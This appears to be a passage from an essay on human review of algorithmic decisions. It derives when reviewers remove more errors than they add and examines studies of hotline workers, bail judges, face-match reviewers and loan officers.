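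That last step is doubtful. A benefit claimant accused of fraud has her own strong interest in being able to avoid punishment by being honest, which is close to what Jorgensen thinks the law owes people. If the agency treats the classifier's flag as proof, honesty doesn't protect her, because she was flagged for resembling other claimants.

Huq tentatively proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". By this he means that the system must be calibrated in the statistical sense, must not rely on flawed training data, and must meet the usual industry standards. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right to a human decision has failed, both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, rather than rely only on involving a person in each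 decision.

Huq's comparison with criminal trials can be used to argue against him. Courts accept some wrongful convictions, but only after each defendant has had a chance to answer the charge. Nobody would tell an innocent prisoner that he didn't need a hearing because courts are accurate on average.

Testing the system is also a poor substitute for hearing from the people whose cases it decides. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. An audit cannot find facts that nobody recorded. It could have found that the background check system used on Taylor often mistook one person for another, but someone would still have had to correct her file.

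Huq also concedes that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative element. The late benefit claim has such an element, so on cases like it he and Binns agree more than their conclusions suggest.

### The duty that remains

None of these replies resolves the lender's original choice. The 300 people whom better data would help are also individuals, each with a single application, and it would be odd to tell them that respect for individuals required the lender to help 100 others instead. A right to review that always overrode accuracy would be unfair to them.

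A more limited premise is still defensible. An organisation that may seriously harm people by applying a general rule owes each of them a real chance to show that the rule doesn't fit their case. How much it must spend on this depends on the harm and on what other people would lose as a result of the spending. The lender could spend most of its money on data, as long as it keeps enough for someone to read an employment contract when a refused applicant sends one in. It couldn't abolish review just because decisions would be slightly better on average. The minimum spending on review would be much higher for a jail or a benefits agency.

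Even a judgement on a person's own case has to rely on some generalisation, and it doesn't always require a human. Software that can read a contract and correct the score might be enough for a simple loan, but deciding whether a parent had a good enough excuse still requires a person with the power to accept it.

However, applicants are owed a real chance, which requires a reviewer who can tell, at least some of the time, which refusals were mistaken. A reviewer who overturned refusals at random would help some people who deserved it, but no more reliably than tossing a coin.

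## When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer who overturns wrong outputs will sometimes overturn right ones too. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how good the reviewer is and how many outputs were wrong to begin with. If the system is accurate, even a fairly good reviewer can make the results worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in 2025 that simply adding a human "does not inherently ensure better outcomes".

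### The break-even error rate

Take a decision with only two possible outcomes, such as approval or refusal, so that overturning a wrong output always puts it right. Three numbers matter:

- e is the share of outputs that are wrong before review.
- s is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns.
- f is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns by mistake.

After review, the errors are the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed plus the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

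error rate after review = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f.

This is lower than e only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil, so that es is greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives

e > f ÷ (s + f).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. For a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or 7.7%. This reviewer would reduce errors in a system that is wrong 10% of the time but increase them in one that is wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who overturns outputs at random has s equal to f, so helps only if more than half of the outputs are wrong.

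The same condition can be written as a ratio, s/f > (1 − e)/e, which shows how quickly the task gets harder as the system improves:

| System's error rate | s/f must be above | Most that a reviewer who catches 60% of errors can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 25.7% of right outputs |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2% |

Psychologists worked out this problem long before anyone reviewed AI decisions. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) asked when a psychological test produces more correct diagnoses than going by how common a condition is. Vrieze's university slides, *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, give the share of people a test classifies correctly as Pα + Qβ, where P and Q are the shares of people with and without the condition, and α and β are the shares of each group that the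 test gets right. If the "condition" is being a wrong output, this becomes es + (1 − e)(1 − f), the accuracy after review, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, s is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f is the share of right outputs that they mistakenly overturn.

Meehl and Rosen complained that researchers rarely reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether most tests were worth using. Similarly, if an organisation reports only how many decisions its reviewers overturned, nobody can tell whether review removes more errors than it adds.

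Review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overturns are right, since es has to exceed (1 − e)f. (The same rule applied to Meehl's professor with the broken leg.) An organisation can therefore use a simpler check, which doesn't require knowing e, s or f, if it can find out whether a sample of its overturns were right.

The break-even rate also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. In the earlier benefits example, the classifier was wrong about 2,060 of 100,000 claims, but 1,960 of those errors were among the 3,860 claims it flagged. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 5% of right outputs would have very different effects in the two groups:

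| | Reviews every claim | Reviews only flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among claims reviewed | 2.1% | 50.8% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 1,236 | 1,176 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 4,897 | 95 |
| Errors left among all 100,000 claims | 5,721 | 979 |

Reviewing everything nearly triples the number of errors, while reviewing only the flagged claims cuts it by more than half. This comparison assumes the reviewer is equally good at both tasks, which may well be false, but the gap between the results is too large for that to matter much.

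### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval have counted as equally bad. Suppose that all the outputs under review are refusals. Let m be the cost of leaving a wrongful refusal in place, and w the cost of approving someone the system was right to refuse. Review then lowers the expected cost if

s/f > (1 − e)/e × w/m.

If 10% of the refusals are wrong and a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful approval, the required ratio falls from 9 to 3. But the bank in the earlier example, which refused anyone above a 10% risk, treated a default as nine times as bad as turning away a sound borrower. By that standard the ratio rises to 81, so a review that is worthwhile for applicants can still waste the bank's money.

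The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives a medical example. A dermatologist and a machine each classify 90% of moles correctly but make different mistakes. Because a missed cancer can kill and an unnecessary biopsy is only a nuisance, the best policy may be to biopsy any mole that either one flags as possible cancer. This increases the total number of errors but reduces missed cancers. In effect, the dermatologist can overturn the machine when it classifies a mole as harmless, but not when it flags one as possible cancer.

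Review also costs time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Let q be the probability that a figure is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of checking it, and r the chance that it is still wrong after the check. Checking is worthwhile only if

q < 1 − r − c/L.

If a check costs £20, an error costs £500, and 3% of figures are still wrong after a check, staff should check any figure that is less than 93% likely to be correct. If an error costs only £25, the cutoff drops to 17%, so the same confidence threshold won't suit both kinds of figure.

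*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applied a similar calculation to an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written drafts. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer was given the error rate, and it almost always checked either everything or nothing, switching near 4.5%. When it did check, it caught every planted error (s = 100%), which few human reviewers do.

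### Sensitivity and leaning

A reviewer can't easily raise s and lower f at the same time. Someone who becomes more willing to overturn outputs will catch more wrong ones but also reverse more right ones. *Signal detection theory* treats a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case and their readiness to give one answer over the other as separate quantities.

In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) use eye pressure to show how moving a cutoff trades one kind of error for another. In their example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have readings from 10 to 50, so no cutoff can separate the two groups perfectly. A doctor who lowers the cutoff from 30 to 20 will find more glaucoma but will also alarm more healthy patients. Only better evidence, with less overlap between the groups, would reduce both missed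 cases and false alarms.

For a reviewer, the two groups are wrong outputs and right ones, and the "reading" is how suspicious a case looks. The usual measure of *sensitivity* is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(s) − z(f).

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of wrong outputs and spoils 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2. So does a more cautious reviewer who catches 50% and spoils 2.3%. They are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but the first has a break-even error rate of 16% and the second has one of 4.4%. The rates differ only because the first reviewer is more willing to call an output wrong, a tendency researchers call response bias or the criterion.

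Swets and his co-authors also give a formula for the best cutoff. If overturning a correct output is as harmful as leaving a wrong one in place, the formula implies that a reviewer should overturn an output only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to appear if the output is wrong as if it is right, where e is the system's error rate. At a 10% error rate, the evidence has to be at least nine times as likely. A signed employment contract might meet that standard, but a vague feeling that an applicant is reliable probably won't.

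In theory, a reviewer who knew the error rate and weighed evidence correctly would never make the results worse, because they would overturn an output only when the evidence was strong enough. But reviewers often know neither how accurate the system is nor how reliable their own suspicions are.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. This approach distinguishes reviewers' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from their leaning toward accepting or rejecting outputs in general. Telling reviewers the error rate may correct their leaning, but it won't help them recognize errors they can't already see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces and too little time among the things that can stop people noticing the relevant cues.

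### Reviewing difficult face matches

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) measured both s and f for people checking face recognition. The study used pairs of photos that four commercial algorithms could mistake for the same person. These algorithms give each pair a similarity score and declare a match if the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the photos in those that remain look more alike.

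The researchers sorted pairs of different people into three bands. Pairs in the least strict band would pass a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 comparisons between different people, while pairs in the strictest band would pass one that lets through only one in 100,000. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged nine pairs showing different people (three from each band) and three showing the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same.

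| | Least strict band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|
| False matches that reviewers accepted | 8.5% | 21% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.24 |
| Leaning towards "different" (c) | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true matches. The fall in c follows from the higher share of false matches they accepted. It doesn't mean that they became less suspicious, because they saw the bands mixed together in random order.

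Edakoth and colleagues emphasise that even untrained people caught about 80% of the false matches in the strictest band, and see this as evidence of the value of human review. But that figure is only s. Rejecting a third of the true matches gives an f of 33%, so the break-even error rate is

0.33 ÷ (0.79 + 0.33) = 29%.

These reviewers would add more errors than they removed unless more than 29% of the algorithm's matches were false. In the least strict band, the threshold is only slightly lower, at 27%, because the high f matters more than the improvement in s.

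Whether 29% is a demanding standard depends on the use. Suppose a passport gate wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000. Even if one traveller in a thousand carried a stranger's passport, only about one traveller in 100 million would get through by a false match. The true figure would be higher because real impostors choose passports with similar faces. It would still be far below 29% of all matches, so a reviewer who checked every match would mostly delay honest travellers.

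Now suppose the police compare one photo with a million others at the same threshold. They can expect about ten false matches and at most one true match, assuming one photo per person, so around 90% of the matches are wrong. Reviewers like those in the study would remove about eight of the ten false matches. They would also reject the true match a third of the time, and when they kept it, about two false matches would remain with it.

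The 29% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work. For each algorithm, the researchers picked the most similar pairs of different people in each band and the least similar true matches above the strictest threshold, so reviewers would surely recognise more than 67% of typical true matches. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different", and the researchers also counted "I am not sure" as "different". Trained examiners would probably also do better.

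The volunteers also did not see the algorithm's output, so the study measures how well people can tell these faces apart. In practice, automation bias could change the result, because a reviewer who knows that the software has declared a match may be more inclined to accept it. This would lower f but also s.

Its most worrying finding for human review is that the two problems get worse together. A stricter threshold lowers e, so the reviewer needs a higher ratio of s to f, and the remaining errors are also harder to spot. Signal detection theory shows how much this matters. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 and the ideal cutoff would correct 379 and spoil 153, leaving 774 errors. With a d′ of 1.24, the best possible reviewer would correct 125 and spoil 75, leaving 950. (This assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs.)

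The choice of algorithm also affected how well reviewers performed. In the strictest band, reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across the four algorithms, although the algorithms themselves were similarly accurate. An organisation that plans to rely on reviewers therefore has reason to test which system's mistakes they can detect.

### Sending only some cases to a person

Review works best where errors are common, so an organisation might send reviewers only the cases the system is likely to get wrong. The simplest method is the *reject option*, in which the classifier makes no decision if its confidence is below a cutoff. A lender could automate every decision where the model's confidence is at least 90% and give the rest to loan officers.

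The reject option sends cases to loan officers whether or not they are any better at them than the model. Suppose the model is wrong about 30% of applicants with irregular earnings and 30% of those with new businesses. Loan officers are wrong about 10% of the first group, because they can read payslips, and 40% of the second. The reject option sends both groups to the officers. *Learning to defer* trains the system on the officers' past decisions as well as on outcomes, so that it sends them only the applicants with irregular earnings. The lender needs records of how its officers decided and whether they were right, though, and these may be out of date once the staff change.

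Routing by confidence also misses confident mistakes, such as the 99.9% estimate for the nurse, and mistakes about facts that weren't on the form.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how many errors can go undetected. She used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, and compared its labels with human coders' labels. A rule then flagged for review every output with a confidence score below 0.99.

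In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs. Across all outputs, 30.4% differed from the human label, compared with 16.4% of those the rule didn't flag. This implies that about 55% of the flagged outputs differed, so reviewers received a much higher share of possible errors than if they had checked outputs at random. But they would not see about a third of all the disagreements, because the rule didn't flag them.

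The share of outputs the rule flagged also depended heavily on the system's setup, ranging from 0.9% to 41% across eight versions with almost the same accuracy. The lowest figure came from a version that wrote out its reasoning first, and the score may have been taken from a point before its final answer. Checking where the versions disagreed wouldn't have solved the problem either, since all eight gave the same label for 191 questions that the human coders had labelled differently, though some of the coders' labels may be wrong. Yorke didn't test any reviewers, so the study covers which cases would reach them but not what they would do.

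The remedy is to review some unflagged cases as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits, in which an AI flagged suspicious cases for staff. When staff reviewed only flagged cases and corrected every real error the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27. The AI could not detect some types of error, and improving its detection of other types did not reduce them.

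An organisation can also change what happens when a person and a machine disagree. Debevoise & Plimpton describe a workflow for mammograms from a study in *The Lancet*. One radiologist, who knows the machine's result, checks the scans that the machine classified as clearly normal. A different radiologist reads the rest without knowing whether the machine classified them as uncertain or as cancer with high confidence. If this radiologist calls a scan normal when the machine classified it as cancer with high confidence, a warning prompts the same radiologist or another one to look again.

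Requiring two reviewers to agree before overturning an output can protect many correct outputs. If two independent reviewers with the rates from the strictest face-matching band both had to reject a match, s would fall from 79% to 62%, but f would fall from 33% to 11%. The break-even error rate would drop from 29% to 15%. The real gain would be smaller because people tend to find the same pairs difficult.

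### Cases that people bring themselves

Review on request selects cases in a way that no confidence score can, because the person affected may know that the system is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review and only 10% of the others do, reviewers see 40 wrong refusals and 90 right ones. The error rate is then about 31% among reviewed cases, compared with 10% among all refusals, and the ratio of s to f above which review removes more errors than it adds falls from 9 to 2.25.

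Applicants can also bring new evidence, which helps the reviewer catch more of the system's errors. *Auditing for Human Expertise* gives a medical example. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but a standard risk score for patients with internal bleeding doesn't take them into account, and they may not be in the patient's records. A doctor can find out by asking the patient.

The selection works only if wrongly refused people are more likely to ask for a review than correctly refused people. If everyone challenged every refusal, the error rate among reviewed cases would go back to 10%. In the example, 60 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants never reach a reviewer. Some people won't know they can ask, and others won't have the time or the documents. Others may not know what to object to, like the security guard when he confirmed his income to Centrelink.

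According to the source of the blood-thinner example, the medication is more likely to be missing from the records of patients who have had little contact with the health system, such as members of underserved groups. People with incomplete records may have the most to tell a reviewer, but they may also be among the least likely to request a review if they are less used to dealing with institutions.

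### Testing whether reviewers know something the model doesn't

Before paying for reviewers, an organisation can test whether they know more than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* turns the idea of comparing people with identical records into a practical test with four steps:

1. Pair up cases in which the model's inputs are the same.
2. Count the experts' errors.
3. Swap the experts' two decisions in randomly chosen pairs, and count the errors again.
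4. Repeat the swapping many times. If the experts' real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, they must have been using something other than those inputs.

The study applied this method to 3,617 emergency patients with internal bleeding. It compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for eight facts such as pulse and blood pressure, and uses the patient's sex to interpret one of them. In most of the 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' two decisions made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44 remaining pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and discharged the other. If they had been guessing, such a result would be about as likely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin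 tosses.

But the doctors were less accurate than the score. They made the right decision for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have done so for 79%. The doctors' accuracy was low largely because they admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% needed it. This caution was sensible, because sending home a patient who needs a hospital is worse than admitting one who doesn't. The rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed a hospital, while the doctors sent home about 1%.

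The test is hard to apply to models with many inputs, because exact matches are rare, and it doesn't show which cases the experts should see. It also requires outcomes for everyone. The hospital could find out whether patients it had sent home came back, but a lender can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) divided the same patients into seven groups whose members simple models could barely distinguish, to find out where doctors are most useful. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy left only one group to doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of patients who didn't need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors.

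That policy also caught 97.4% of the patients who needed admission, down from 99.7%. This is below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines, so Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use. They also compared all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, and the one that looks best in such a comparison will usually do slightly worse on new patients. Adding the doctors' judgement to the predictions for every group reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

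Even real extra information may not reduce the number of errors. In the chest X-ray task that Alur and colleagues studied, there were 148 images in which all eight algorithms found a collapsed lung. The published rates imply that they were wrong about 42 of these, judging by the majority vote of five radiologists. Three other radiologists read the same images. If each had been able to overturn the algorithms, the results would have been:

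| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left (from 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 |

All three could tell right outputs from wrong ones better than chance, but two would have removed one error each and the third would have added nine.

The radiologists' judgement was still useful evidence. When the first radiologist disagreed with the algorithms, the chance that the algorithms were wrong rose from 28% to 51%. A 51% chance barely justifies changing the diagnosis, but it is a good reason to examine the patient again or order another scan.

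## How well reviewers overturn wrong outputs in practice

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate. A software fault then made some scores wrong. Researchers could not ethically show staff false scores about real families, so the fault was a rare chance to test premise 3, that a person who examines a case can recognise the system's errors.

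### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The score came from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of pieces of administrative data, such as a family's criminal records and earlier dealings with child welfare. For each child, the tool estimated the chances of another hotline call and of the authorities removing the child from home, and scored each from 1 to 20. The hotline worker saw the highest score. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

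The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so part of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right. The data covered 11,802 referrals and excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate.

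Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the others. If they had followed only the score, the two rates would have been the same. Some families should have had the "mandatory" label but had a removal score more than 12 points too low. Workers were as likely to investigate these families as those that did get the label.

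This is good evidence that reviewers can make up for a faulty output, but the conditions were favourable. The workers could open the original records, so they could read a family history that the software had counted as zero. They had also heard the call and had learned the job before the score existed. They may never have noticed that any score was wrong, since reading the file and giving the score only moderate weight would have produced the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who joined later, and had always worked with a score, would do as well.

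The benchmark was also the corrected score, which is a prediction, not a record of what happened to the children. Later case openings are a partial check: among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had understated, but for only 15% of the others. However, the same family history may have swayed the social workers, and nobody knows what they would have found in the families that the hotline didn't investigate.

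The workers were much less successful with overstated risk. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls mistakenly labeled "mandatory", compared with 34% of all calls with that label. At lower scores, there was no clear difference between calls with overstated scores and those with correct scores. Overstated risk produces false positives, which are the errors that people who request a review want corrected.

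The fault was also in the tool's inputs rather than its design assumptions. A worker could find a missing referral by opening the file, but could not learn from any file whether removal from home was a good measure of harm. Officials decide on removals, so a model that predicts removal is partly predicting what officials will do.

The county fixed the query fault. Allegheny County (2019) reported that it had introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, after an independent evaluation of the first. The county still uses the tool, according to its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. In 2019 the county described it as the likelihood of foster care placement. If the tool still predicts placements, the new wording presents a disputable design assumption, that placement indicates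 harm, as fact.

### Following too much and following too little

People can misjudge an automated output in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, and psychologists divide the mistakes it causes into two types. In an *omission error*, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a hotline worker ignores a worrying call because its score is low. In a *commission error*, the person acts on a wrong output, as when the worker sends an investigator because of a high score that the file contradicts.

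*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong, even if the system is still more accurate than the person. It leads reviewers to overturn too many outputs, whereas automation bias leads them to overturn too few, whether the outputs are right or wrong.

The hotline workers partly followed the tool. They investigated 58% of the calls it would have labelled "mandatory" before it arrived, and 71% of the calls with that label afterwards. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families they chose.

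Prison staff in Catalonia seem to follow their tool much more closely. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that people who use RisCanvi, the reoffending score discussed earlier, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Singh and Castillo found that RisCanvi was right about only 71.5% of released prisoners. If it was equally accurate in the cases staff reviewed, they could have corrected at most about one in nine of its errors by changing 3.2% of its outputs. This doesn't prove automation bias, because staff often had no evidence from which they could have predicted who would reoffend.

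Agreement with a score doesn't show that the score influenced anyone. In the college-admissions experiment, applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to get in, but Lee and colleagues found that showing officers the higher of two models' scores made no measurable difference to an applicant's chances. This held even for applicants who got a 9 or 10 out of 10 from at least one model, who were much more likely than most to be admitted. The officers probably favoured applicants with strong records, and the models gave those same applicants high scores.

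Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or gave it weight but understood that small differences meant little. Their experiment also can't show whether the officers decided well, because a university has no correct list of whom to admit.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, the child-welfare caseworkers said that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. They did not object in principle to using algorithms. Their criticisms may well be fair, but a caseworker could make them about any score, so they don't help to identify which scores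 are wrong.

### Bail judges who overturned an algorithm

The most discouraging evidence about reviewers comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overturned 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

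The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, which the study measured by new arrests. (I will call either event "misconduct", as the study does.)

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because more people are free to commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare those 80 with the 80 who got the lowest scores from the algorithm. If 16 of the judge's 80 commit misconduct (20%) but only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have (15%), the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

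But nobody can observe what all of the algorithm's 80 would have done. Suppose the judge released 70 of them, of whom 10 committed misconduct, and detained the other 10. If none of the detained people would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 10 in 80, or 12.5%. If all of them would have, it would be 20 in 80, or 25%. The judge's 20% lies between the two, so we can't tell from the records alone who chose better. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with real data. Depending on which extreme they assumed, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be as low as 0% or as high as 98%.

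Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse. The bail study got around it by using differences between judges:

1. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely decided who got which judge. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants.
2. Release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. The most lenient judges' records show how many of the people whom stricter judges would have detained went on to commit misconduct.
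3. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of 14.7% for misconduct if the judges had released everyone.
4. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and they report the same figures in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The result held under several changes of method, including one that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

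An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If these figures are right, the judges detained people who were less risky, on average, than those they released. But the 14.7% could easily be off by two points, so this comparison is less certain than the one with the algorithm.

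These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The report included some facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's concerns. But a judge who never asks why someone missed an earlier hearing can't discover that he was in hospital. The study is therefore a fair test of quick review of every case, but a weaker guide to how well reviewers do when they examine new evidence from the person affected.

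### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues couldn't measure each judge's skill precisely, so they compared the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overturned recommendations about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used, such as whether the defendant was on probation. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a law degree didn't reliably predict which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

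The judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't consider. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports mentioned aggravating factors, although those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones attached far more to demographic factors such as race.

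The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. In the four shifts after they heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or other serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

These comparisons only suggest why some judges did better, but they show that access to extra facts isn't enough. Both groups saw the same kind of report, and the extra facts seem to have helped one group and misled the other.

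### Reviewers with nothing to add

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran a laboratory experiment with reviewers who had no extra facts. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 pupils, such as their favourite subject and their family's social status, and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave almost identical answers, and the researchers told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

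The experiment required 108 participants to accept the recommendations and allowed the other 184 to change them. Those who could make changes did slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. They changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply approving them. But they changed only 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. They also made smaller changes to these, averaging 9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3.

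Sele and Chugunova conclude that such monitors fail as an "emergency brake". They are right, but carelessness may not be the reason. A recommendation based on nine facts about a pupil will be badly wrong when that pupil does much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and the profile may give no sign of this. The participants had no interview or school report that might have revealed it. They were also judging pupils in another country's school system and got no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

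The experiment also showed some automation bias. When participants changed a recommendation, they moved it slightly less if it came from the model than from a person. There was no sign of algorithm aversion. Participants who had to accept the recommendations chose the model over a person as their source 66% of the time.

### A bias the reviewers knew about

None of these studies tests whether reviewers will correct a disputable design assumption. The closest is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or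 decided how much of a small loan to repay.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" system that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

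The professionals followed the two systems about equally, and neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected their choices. They tended to favour women without a system, showed no such preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic one. The fair system didn't remove their preference for Germans. The preferences they had stated beforehand influenced their choices about equally with either system or none.

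The instructions pointed out the questionable design choice to these reviewers, and they still didn't correct for it. Their pay may explain why. It depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and following either system would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. Because the experiment rewarded good predictions and not fairness, it can't distinguish people who overlooked the discrimination from people who accepted it for the money. The 13 participants interviewed afterward said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

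The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on what human oversight is compared with. The professionals discriminated against women more with the generic system than without it, but they followed it so loosely that they probably discriminated less than the system would have by itself.

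### Why the results differ

One reason is that some reviewers have information the system lacks. The hotline workers had the caller's account and the correct records, whereas the students in Switzerland had only the facts the model had already used. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

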